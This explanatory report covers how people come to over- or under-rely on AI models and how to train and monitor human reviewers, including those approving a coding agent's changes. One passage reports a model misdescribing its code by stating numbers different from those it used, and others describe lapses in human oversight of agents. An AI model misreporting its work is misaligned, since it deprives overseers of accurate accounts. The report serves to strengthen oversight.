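A reviewer who judges a model by how often it agrees with her can underrate or overrate it. Suppose she decides whether to pay or reject injury claims, and is right on 90% of them when working alone, while the model is right on 70%. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of claims, so she will slightly underrate the model. But if the model also makes every mistake that she makes, they will agree on 80%, and she will overrate it because she will count the 10% of claims that both get wrong as correct.

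A tally at the end, like the one Yin and colleagues used, corrects the overseer's overall estimate, but she can't learn from it which claims the model got wrong. For that she needs the right answer after each case, or at least a tally for each region.

### Committing to an answer first

Judging alone may also make people less likely to accept wrong advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 people, who were asked to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and choose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

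Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a note on the AI's confidence. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, which the researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it.

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
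|---|---|---|---|
| Right, on all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | no AI to follow | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance (d = 0.36, a small to medium effect), but when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the cases, the averages imply that people chose correctly on about 67% of those cases with the forcing designs and 72% without them. So the designs seem to have made people reject more of the AI's suggestions, including some correct ones.

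People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Their trust and their willingness to use the system frequently were also slightly lower, but not significantly across the whole sample. These differences were clearer among people who said they enjoy demanding thinking. Their trust was 3.56 with the forcing designs and 3.89 without, and their willingness to use the system was 3.44 compared with 3.75. Yet these people also benefited most clearly, following the AI's wrong choice of ingredient 57% of the time with the forcing designs and 77% without. Among the others, the fall from 50% to 37% was not significant. An insurer that chose its training format by trainee ratings could therefore drop the format that helped most.

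These results don't establish that answering first works, because Buçinca and colleagues combined it with the waiting and clicking designs in their main analysis. They found no significant differences among the three, but that doesn't show that each one helped. The designs were also in place throughout the task. If an insurer makes reviewers answer first for twenty practice claims, then shows them the model's draft as soon as they open a real one, they may not keep the habit. The lower ratings are less of a problem in training, because reviewers can't opt out of it and it ends after a few hours.

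People who answer first may also cling to their answer, as described earlier, and Guo's reanalysis of the re-arrest experiment found that they became slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. The best reason to include this step during practice is that it lets trainees and trainers see how well each person does alone.

### Teaching people about AI in general

An employer may prefer a general course on AI because it can use the same one for every system. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied whether teaching laypeople about machine learning changes how much they rely on models. According to the summary in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), the teaching reduced overreliance among people who performed well on the task but did not affect reliance among those who performed poorly.

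One explanation is that a general lesson teaches people that models make mistakes but not how to recognise one. A reviewer who knows injury claims well can use the lesson because she can tell when a draft looks odd. A beginner who has learned to be careful still has to work out which drafts need closer checking. If so, beginners will benefit least from a general course, even though they need the most help.

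A narrower lesson may help more. He and colleagues also describe an experiment led by Chiang in which people had a brief session on how a model's performance can differ on data unlike its training data. The session reduced their overreliance on the model in such cases. The insurer could similarly warn reviewers that its model was trained on few claims for electric scooters. Reviewers can act on that immediately because the type of vehicle is on the form.

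Looking only at people who have taken a general course makes it easy to overrate the course. If trained reviewers accept 20% of the model's wrong drafts, the course might have halved that rate or had no effect. Finding out which requires a comparable group of untrained reviewers working on the same drafts.

### Correcting trainees' views of their own skill

When a reviewer and the model disagree, she has to judge which of them is more likely to be right. That depends on her own accuracy, s, as well as the model's, q. For a yes-or-no decision, if their mistakes are independent, the odds that the model is right when they disagree are

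[q/(1 − q)] ÷ [s/(1 − s)].

With s = 0.9 on both kinds of claim, the model is right in about 21% of disagreements on injuries (q = 0.7) and about 92% of those on car repairs (q = 0.99), so she should keep her own answer on injuries and accept the model's on car repairs. But if she thinks she is right on only 60% of injury claims, she will calculate a 61% chance that the model is right, and switch when she shouldn't. He (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, concludes from a series of experiments that misjudging an AI's competence can cause overreliance, while misjudging one's own can cause underreliance. By the formula, either mistake can cause overreliance or underreliance, depending on its direction.

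It also shows how correcting a trainee's view of her own accuracy can backfire. Suppose she is right on 90% of car repairs and the model is right on 99%, but she thinks the figures are 80% and 85%. She follows the model when they disagree, so she gets 99% right. If a tutorial then corrects her estimate of her own accuracy but not the model's, she will think she is more accurate than the model and start overruling it. Her accuracy will drop to 90%, which means ten times as many errors.

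#### A tutorial that seemed to help some and harm others

He and colleagues tested such a tutorial on 249 people who answered multiple-choice logic questions. On each question, people gave an answer, saw the AI's, and made a final choice. They did six questions, then four practice questions, then six more, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right. The AI was right on four questions in each set of six and on two of the four practice questions. Half of the people got the tutorial, which showed them the right answer after each practice question and, if they were wrong, explained why. The rest did the same practice questions without feedback.

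On the first six questions, 101 people overestimated their score. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the right answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for people who estimated their score correctly. The researchers take this as evidence that overconfidence causes underreliance. Underreliance may also cause overestimation, because someone who ignores good advice scores lower and is then more likely to have overestimated their score.

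After the tutorial, people who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve, and people who had underestimated themselves got much worse:

| Before and after the tutorial | Overestimated at first (50 people) | Underestimated at first (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

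The improvements were not significant at the researchers' strict threshold (p < 0.0125), but the declines in the last column were. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial led people who had underrated themselves to overestimate themselves relative to the AI, or that seeing the AI make mistakes made them reluctant to rely on it.

Luck could explain much of this pattern. People who underestimate their score on a six-question test have often scored unusually well, and lucky scores tend to fall the next time. Across all 12 test questions, the average score was 57% and the standard deviation was 16 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 14 points among people of equal ability, so we would expect roughly the same fall, from 73% to 55%, without any tutorial.

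The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial made people better at judging themselves. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but this analysis left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. The remaining people's second estimates would probably have been closer even without the tutorial.

The researchers assigned people to the tutorial at random, so comparing those who got it with those who didn't avoids the problem. On the last six questions, the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure of accuracy or reliance. The experiment therefore establishes neither the benefit nor the harm, though the car-repair example shows that harm is possible.

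He and colleagues recommend that tutorials cover the strengths and weaknesses of both the person and the AI. After practice, the insurer could show the trainee a table of her accuracy when working alone, the model's accuracy, and the accuracy of her final decisions, with separate figures for injuries and car repairs. The model's figures should come from its full record, not the practice set. The trainee's figures will be rough after only twenty claims, so the table should include the number of claims behind each figure.

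### Which elements researchers have tested separately

Few experiments have changed one of these elements while keeping the rest of the training the same.

| Element | How researchers tested it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | Separately (Yin and colleagues) | Changed how often people followed the model |
| The model's score on earlier cases | Separately (Yin and colleagues) | Changed how often people followed the model |
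| Accuracy gauge, examples or slider | Separately, but with only 16 to 24 people each in the version where preparation helped (Kocielnik and colleagues) | The slider raised acceptance, and the evidence for the gauge was weaker |
| Answering first | Together with waiting and clicking (Buçinca and colleagues) | Less overreliance, with no gain in overall accuracy |
| Right answers and explanations of mistakes | Together, against the same cases without them (He and colleagues) | No significant difference in later reliance |

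The elements with the clearest separate effects therefore change how much people rely on a model, but nobody has shown that they improve people's choice of when to rely on it. The lessons that raised accuracy in the traffic-light experiment combined several elements, so the gain cannot be attributed to any one of them.

The tutorial on logic questions comes closest to isolating the effect of telling trainees the right answer, but it had only four practice questions and no lesson about where the AI fails, so its null result is a weak reason to leave out the right answers. Without them, a trainee is likely to judge the model by how often it agrees with her, and the insurer can't show her the errors that she and the model share.

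## Keeping reliance calibrated after onboarding

A reviewer can leave onboarding with well-calibrated habits and lose them at work. A long run of correct drafts may lead her to check less, and errors may be so rare that she overlooks them. The vendor may also replace the model she learned about with one that fails on different claims.

### Approving more as experience grows

Coding agents provide some of the best field evidence on how people check AI models' work, because the software records what users approve and when they step in. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs code on a user's computer. In early 2026, it needed the user's approval for each action by default. That February, Anthropic published a study of how users' habits change with experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users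 let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, on about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. A user who reviews each action before it runs can refuse a bad one at the prompt and seldom has to interrupt, while a user who lets the agent run has to watch for trouble and stop it. The extra interruptions suggest that experienced users still pay some attention, but these interruptions may only replace refusals that a new user would have made earlier.

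There are other explanations for the rise in automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that some people may simply have changed a default they didn't like. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, which could mean that the agent made fewer mistakes or that people noticed fewer.

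To tell complacency from better supervision, we need to know how many of the agent's mistakes people catch. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured this with 1,053 hired professional testers in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not really run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

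This fits the idea that a long run of harmless prompts makes people check less carefully. But testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach a fiftieth one, which could explain part of the fall. People guarding their own work might do better than 13.6%, since the testers had none of their own code at risk and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts.

That product, auto mode, uses an automated check to decide which actions to block. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and the testers caught only six of those it allowed. Adding the testers' approval to the check would therefore have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those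 in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, and the difference between the two figures suggests that they save their attention for decisions where their judgement matters more. Delegating more can also go with skill. In a study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that people who knew more about the field they were working in got more work from the agent per instruction and succeeded somewhat more often.

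Giving up step-by-step approval is reasonable when the approvals catch little and something else catches the dangerous actions, but doing so without a replacement is complacent. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped all permission checks.

If a reviewer at the insurer starts opening fewer files, that is probably harmless for car repairs but likely a sign of complacency for injury claims. The insurer can check by measuring how many known errors she catches.

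### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer who keeps checking may overlook an error if she rarely sees one. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that in their task, cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed.

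Experts also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread them over nine months, so the share of cases with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to a radiologist who expected them.

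Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers. But they argue that motivation can't easily explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake.

People who search for rare targets can mostly still recognise them but become less willing to report them. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made people's signal-detection criterion much stricter (a standardised difference of 1.80) but had no significant effect on their sensitivity (0.13). Smaller studies reported larger shifts in criterion, so publication bias may have inflated the 1.80 figure.

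Some of this shift is sensible. Suppose, as before, that accepting a wrong draft wastes 50 minutes and rejecting a right one wastes 10. The reviewer should then reject a draft once the odds that it is wrong exceed one to five. If half of all drafts are wrong, she should reject any draft that doesn't look clearly right. If one in 100 is wrong, she should reject a draft only when it shows a sign about 20 times as common among wrong drafts as among right ones. The stricter criterion does harm when missing an error is far worse than raising a false alarm, as with cancer, or when people also stop searching too soon.

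One kind of error can be rare even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who often finds mistakes on injury claims may still miss a type of fraud that the model misjudges once in a thousand claims.

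### Planting known errors

Most of the obvious remedies for low prevalence have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven in 2007, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting bursts of trials with many targets and giving feedback on them. In the version Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. Ten bursts of 40 images, half with targets, lowered their miss rate to what it was when targets were common. The bursts also produced more false alarms, and Chen and Howe say the effect of the bursts fades within a few dozen trials.

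Many airports instead show screeners fictional threats continuously. A *threat image projection* system adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, then tells the screener that the threat was fictional. The system also scores the screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

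#### What planted errors teach people to find

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested scattered planting in the laboratory. Students searched for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and a T was present in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers mixed in another 50 displays, each containing a T, and pointed it out after each response, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

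In a second experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. If every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the target planted more often, which may explain this result. As in the Berlin spacecraft experiments, people became better only at catching the kind of failure they had seen, so an insurer should plant every kind of error it wants its reviewers to find.

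The letters in this experiment shared no features, so the effect of planting one kind of error may carry over better to real errors that resemble it. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a variety of weapons might help people find weapons in general, but they did not test this. They also cite research in which airports that adopted threat image projection detected more threats than airports that had not.

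#### Feedback and honesty

In a fourth experiment, the planted targets helped even without feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect more targets. Feedback still seemed useful for the target that the researchers planted less often, because students without feedback found no more of it than before.

Feedback on every case can have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards a stricter criterion was larger in experiments that gave feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that people were right to report nothing. Repeated confirmation of her approvals could therefore make an overseer of a reliable model less likely to reject a wrong draft. The insurer could give immediate feedback on planted errors and summarise the rest periodically. Summaries after a block of trials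 did not reliably change the criterion, though this evidence came from a single publication.

If planted errors work by making people expect more errors, they correct a reviewer's behaviour by making her overestimate how often the model errs. The insurer should leave planted errors out of the reliability figures it gives her, but it doesn't have to hide that it plants them. Chen and Howe told participants that they had added many displays with a fake target, and why, and the participants still appeared to become more willing to report a target.

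Chen and Howe's experiments also show the limits of the method. They compared planting with having two people examine each image, a standard practice in Australian breast screening. In the version with simulated tumours, planting increased both correct detections and false alarms, and sensitivity stayed about the same. In the version with letters, the time people took to decide that a target was absent averaged 22.8 seconds with planting and 13.5 seconds with double reading. They concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial.

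#### When planting pays for itself

Planting enough errors that they no longer seem rare takes a lot of work. Chen and Howe had to add about 71 planted displays for every 100 ordinary ones to raise the share of targets from 4% to 44%. Suppose the insurer's model errs on 2% of drafts and the insurer wants reviewers to see errors in 10%. It must plant about nine wrong drafts for every 100 real ones, and reviewing those nine at four minutes each takes 36 minutes. Suppose planting also helps reviewers catch an extra eight percentage points of the real errors, about the gain for the more frequently planted letter in the fourth experiment by Becker and colleagues. If each extra error caught saves 50 minutes, planting saves 2 × 0.08 × 50 = 8 minutes. It would be worthwhile only if each one saved more than about 225 minutes, even before counting extra false alarms and the work of creating the drafts.

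A few planted errors can still help measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, because the insurer knows the right answer for each one. For most approved drafts, it never learns whether the reviewer missed something. The estimate for any one reviewer will be rough. If she catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, so the insurer shouldn't discipline her over one month's score.

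Scores can also mislead if planted errors look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 airport screeners rate 600 images containing projected threats. After adjustment for how the images were sampled, 34% looked artificial or implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags. Screeners who learn to spot the artefacts could score well and still miss a real weapon. The insurer should therefore plant errors that its model has made, rather than ones a trainer has invented.

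Planted cases also need careful administration. Evans and colleagues had to invent patient details and keep the planted mammograms out of official reporting. An insurer would have to ensure that approving a planted draft could never trigger a payment. In 2016, GAO, the US government's audit office, found that some airports weren't submitting their threat-projection results to the national database, partly because of incompatible software.

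### When an update changes where the model fails

A reviewer's habits can suddenly become wrong when the vendor updates the model. Bansal and colleagues showed that an update can make an AI more accurate but make the team of person and AI perform worse, because the AI starts failing on cases where the person has learned to trust it. They call an update *compatible* to the extent that the new version still gets right what the old version got right.

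Suppose the insurer's vendor releases a version that is much better on injuries but worse on one kind of car repair:

| Kind of claim | Share of claims | Old error rate | New error rate | What the reviewer should now do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 14% | 30% | 5% | Stop opening the file |
| Windscreen repairs | 10% | 1% | 15% | Start opening the file |
| Other car repairs | 76% | 1% | 1% | Leave the file closed, as before |

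The new version raises overall accuracy from 95% to 97%. With the old version, checks and uncaught errors took about 140 minutes per 100 claims. With the new one, they take about 130 if the reviewer adapts her habits to it, but about 175 if she doesn't, because she still opens the injury files and never sees the errors on windscreens.

After every update, the insurer should run the new version on the same set of cases, compare the two versions' error rates in each region, and retrain reviewers on the regions where the error rate has crossed the checking threshold (10% with the insurer's figures). Retraining should start with regions that have become less reliable, ideally before the new version goes into use, because reviewers' old habits are unsafe there, whereas in regions that have become more reliable they only waste time.

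The comparison needs far more cases than the twenty in a practice set. Even if the new version got 15 of 100 windscreen claims wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be from 9% to 24%. The insurer also has to check for changes within its existing regions. If it had recorded results only for car repairs as a whole, it would have seen the error rate rise from 1% to 2.6%, well below the threshold. By listing the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, it would see that most of them involve windscreens. Like practice cases, the test cases must not come from the model's training data.

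Developers can reduce the need to retrain users when a model is updated. Bansal and colleagues propose adding a penalty during the model's training for errors that the previous version did not make. A heavier penalty preserves more of what users have learned but can make the model somewhat less accurate. In their tests, the first gains in compatibility with the previous version generally reduced accuracy less than later ones. They regard retraining users, for example with summaries of how the two versions differ, as a complement to the penalty, but note that people often can't interpret such summaries. A short list of changed regions with a few examples of each is probably easier to use.

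### Repairing trust after errors

Announcing an update can itself change how much people trust a system. In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) had 300 people judge whether a simulated AI had correctly identified shapes or animals. Some of the shapes and animals were familiar, such as a circle or a dog, and others were obscure or invented. The AI was right on 80% of the first ten items, 20% of the next ten and 80% of the last ten.

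Before the last ten, the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better, announced that its model had been updated, or gave no message. Trust had fallen by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the bad phase, and better accuracy alone restored only part of that loss. The update message brought trust above its original level, and people who saw it ended about 0.7 points higher than those who saw no message. An apology was the next most effective, and denial was the least effective.

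The AI was equally accurate in every group, so its performance didn't justify the extra trust. Across the session, people judged the AI's answers on unfamiliar items correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. They were more likely to accept an answer on an unfamiliar item if the AI had just been right on a familiar one. A reviewer who can easily check the model's arithmetic may likewise trust its reading of a medical report because the sums were correct.

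Higher trust may be an improvement for someone who has lost faith in a good model. But a notice that the insurer's model "has been upgraded" could raise reviewers' trust just as its errors on windscreens become 15 times as common. The notice should list the regions that improved and those that got worse, and reviewers should practise on cases from both. Pareek and colleagues measured trust within a single session, typically 14 minutes long, so their results don't show whether a message's effect persists as people gain more experience with the model.

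### How long training lasts

The same uncertainty applies to onboarding as a whole. The longest gap between training and testing in any onboarding experiment described here was one week, in the later spacecraft experiment. None followed overseers for months, so they provide no basis for choosing between monthly and yearly refreshers.

An insurer can collect this evidence itself by planting errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in its reviewers' catch rate from 80% to 60%, it would need about 80 planted errors soon after onboarding and another 80 some months later. For a team of 20, that is four per person each time, or somewhat more to allow for differences between reviewers. If the catch rate has fallen, the insurer could give a refresher to a randomly chosen half of the team, then plant more errors for everyone before training the rest. A higher catch rate in the retrained half,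 without more needless rejections, would be evidence that the refresher had worked.

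## Designing and testing a sequence for reviewers of a coding agent

Suppose a software company uses a coding agent to write changes to its product, and its engineers review each proposed change (a *pull request*) before accepting (*merging*) it. The agent does three kinds of work. Routine edits correct a message or rename a button. Dependency upgrades install newer versions of outside software that the product relies on. Concurrency changes affect parts of the program that run at the same time, where a mistake may appear only when two events coincide. All figures for this company are illustrative.

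| Region | Share of work | Agent is right | Errors per 100 changes | Error rate above 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 70% | 97% | 2.1 | No |
| Dependency upgrades | 20% | 85% | 3.0 | Yes |
| Concurrency changes | 10% | 60% | 4.0 | Yes |
| All work | 100% | 90.9% | 9.1 | No |

A reviewer who knows only the overall figure would expect an error in 9.1% of changes. With the figures used earlier (a check takes 4 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and each accepted error loses 50 minutes), checking saves time only when the error rate is above 10%. She would therefore check nothing, even though four in ten concurrency changes contain an error and these changes produce 44% of all errors.

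Here a check means running the changed code, reading its tests and tracing what else it affects. Checks and uncaught errors take about 455 minutes per 100 changes if the reviewer checks nothing, 491 if she checks everything, and 295 if she checks only the upgrades and concurrency changes. The sequence should teach the last policy. A real team would need its own time estimates for each region. If checking a concurrency change takes 20 minutes and finds half the errors, the threshold for checking is still 10% when an accepted error takes 400 minutes to deal with, which is modest for a fault that can stop a live service.

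### How people review AI-written code

Public data support dividing the work into regions but are a poor source of error rates. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that projects merged 84.0% of agents' pull requests for housekeeping and 55.4% of those meant to improve performance. Some of this gap may exist because reviewers are more lenient about housekeeping. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) likewise found higher acceptance for maintenance work than for new features and bug fixes.

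A merged change may also have been wrong when the agent submitted it. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), 214 of 475 merged pull requests from agents were revised before merging, and in 102 of them, more than a fifth of all those merged, the revisions fixed functional bugs. Merging also doesn't show that anyone tested the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers decided quickly on agents' attempts to make software faster and mostly gave no reason. One project's owner merged a 19-line change after four minutes without a comment. The company should therefore have engineers test a sample of the agent's past changes in each region instead of counting how many its reviewers approved.

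Reviewers may also approve agents' pull requests more readily as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

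Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved, and the agents received updates during the period. The drop in comments could reflect better code as well as less careful reading, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but that includes time in the queue.

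Survey respondents report both extra caution toward AI-written code and incomplete review of it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for human ones. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, while 19.4% would block a human-written one. But in a survey of 116 people for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25.0% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% said they had at least once accepted code that later revealed a subtle bug. People who more often accepted code because it looked right also tended to report more such bugs (a correlation of 0.66). Both surveys relied on self-reports, not observation of people at work.

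Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment by Singh and others in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Practice on complicated changes may therefore help the company's reviewers more than warnings about AI code.

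### Forty cases in five blocks

The sequence below uses changes that the agent wrote during real work and that engineers have since tested.

| Block | Cases | Wrong | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pretest | 6: one right and one wrong from each region | 3 | None |
| 2. Contrasting pairs | 8: one pair of routine edits, one of upgrades, two of concurrency changes | 4 | After each case |
| 3. Types of failure | 6: three failures of different types, each with a similar change that is right | 3 | After each case |
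| 4. Realistic practice | 10: seven routine edits, two upgrades, one concurrency change | 1 | After each case |
| 5. Final test | 10 new cases: six routine edits, two upgrades, two concurrency changes | 1 | None during the test |

**Pretest.** Trainees review these six cases before they receive any guidance, because a lesson helps only if it improves on what they already do. Six is a judgement call. That is too few cases to assess one person, but the results across a group show whether trainees start out trusting the agent too much or too little.

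Trainees then read one page of guidance, which gives the agent's reliability in each region and a rule to check every upgrade and every concurrency change in full. A rule is safer than a figure alone because nobody has shown that stating a model's accuracy helps people decide when to follow it. The page also warns that half the cases in the next two blocks are wrong, compared with about 9% at work, so that trainees don't expect the practice error rate on the job.

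A contrasting pair might be two changes to how the product saves a file, one that handles two people saving at once and one that loses the first person's work. No experiment has isolated the effect of such pairs, so using them is a judgement call. Giving concurrency two pairs is also a judgement call, although the agent makes the most errors per change there. The wrong change comes first in half the pairs, which keeps failures from bunching together.

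In this block and the next, the trainee reads the request and notes what a correct change must do, and only then opens the agent's code. This adapts the cognitive forcing designs, which reduced overreliance but may also make people reject good advice. After reaching a verdict, she names the line or test result that decided it. Including that step is a judgement call, prompted by the spacecraft trainees who opened all the evidence and still couldn't report what it showed.

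**Types of failure.** People in the spacecraft experiments became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen, so this block contains three kinds: code that does the wrong thing, a change that leaves out a necessary edit, and a report that misdescribes the code. As an example of the third, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes solutions in which Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 misdescribed its code by reporting slightly different numbers from the ones it had used, different enough to materially change what the code did. A reviewer can't catch this by reading only the report.

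**Realistic practice.** Ten random changes with this mix of work would contain no failure 35% of the time, so the designer deliberately includes one failure. The block comes late because it has the error rate trainees will meet at work, and the most recent cases tend to influence people most when they have to look at every case. This placement is inferred from models of learning, and no onboarding experiment has tested it. Ten cases are too few to show an error rate of 3%, so trainees finish by comparing their tally with the agent's full record in each region.

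**Final test.** The test uses ten new changes because trainees might otherwise remember particular ones, as some people memorised words from hotel reviews. Only one of the ten is wrong, because people overlook more errors when errors are rare, and a test full of them would make the reviewers look better than they are. The wrong change is an upgrade for half the trainees and a concurrency change for the other half, and the other change from the same region is always right. No trainee knows in advance how many errors the test contains.

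### A trial with three groups

To find out what the sequence adds, the company needs comparison groups, with chance deciding who joins which:

- The *sequence group* does everything described above.
- The *random-order group* does the same pretest, guidance and final test, and the same 24 training cases with the same feedback, but in a different random order for each person.
- The *guidance group* does the pretest, reads the page of guidance and takes the final test, with no training cases between them.

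Comparing the sequence with random order tests whether the arrangement matters. Shuffling separates the pairs and also moves failures later, so on average 3.3 of the last ten training cases will be wrong, compared with one in the sequence. The trial could therefore show that the arrangement matters, but not whether the pairs or the realistic ending made the difference. Comparing the sequence with guidance alone tests whether several hours of practice are worthwhile.

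The main outcome is a commission error on the final test, meaning that the trainee approves the one wrong change. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates in two groups and p̄ is their average, the number of people needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a 5% two-sided significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For a fall from 20% to 10%, n is about 199 per group, or nearly 600 people across the three groups. If the company splits the 5% equally between the two comparisons, so that testing twice doesn't raise the risk of a false positive, it needs about 242 per group.

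The effect of order alone may well be smaller than ten points. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 906 people per group. Most companies couldn't run a trial that large, but an agent's developer or several large customers together could.

Testing each trainee on more failures would reduce the number of people needed. If each trainee faced three, and her results on them were only moderately correlated (0.3), about 107 people per group would be enough to detect the ten-point fall. But the test would then need 30 cases to keep failures at one in ten, and reviewers would tire.

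If each reviewer sees only one failure, everyone in a group could get the same bug, and the result might hold only for that bug. It would be better to prepare about twenty different failures and distribute them evenly across the groups. The groups should also have similar mixes of experience, because *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* found that respondents with more years of experience reported reading generated code more carefully.

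A delayed test, with ten more new cases, should follow about a month later. Trainees who had a wrong upgrade in the final test now get a wrong concurrency change, and vice versa. Trainees don't get the answers to the final test until they have taken the delayed one, because feedback would train them further. The one-month gap is a judgement call, since the longest gap in the onboarding experiments was a week, while Yu and colleagues observed some reviewers for nearly six months. If a fifth of trainees don't return, the trial must start with about 249 per group to have 199 at the end.

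#### Telling calibration from suspicion

Three quite different kinds of training could all halve commission errors. The table gives illustrative results on the final test.

| | Guidance alone | Training that makes people suspect everything | Training that makes people reject two regions | Training that calibrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the wrong change | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Rejected the right change from the same region | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
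| Rejected right routine edits | 3% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Fully checked upgrades and concurrency changes | 60% | 95% | 60% | 95% |
| Fully checked routine edits | 20% | 85% | 20% | 20% |

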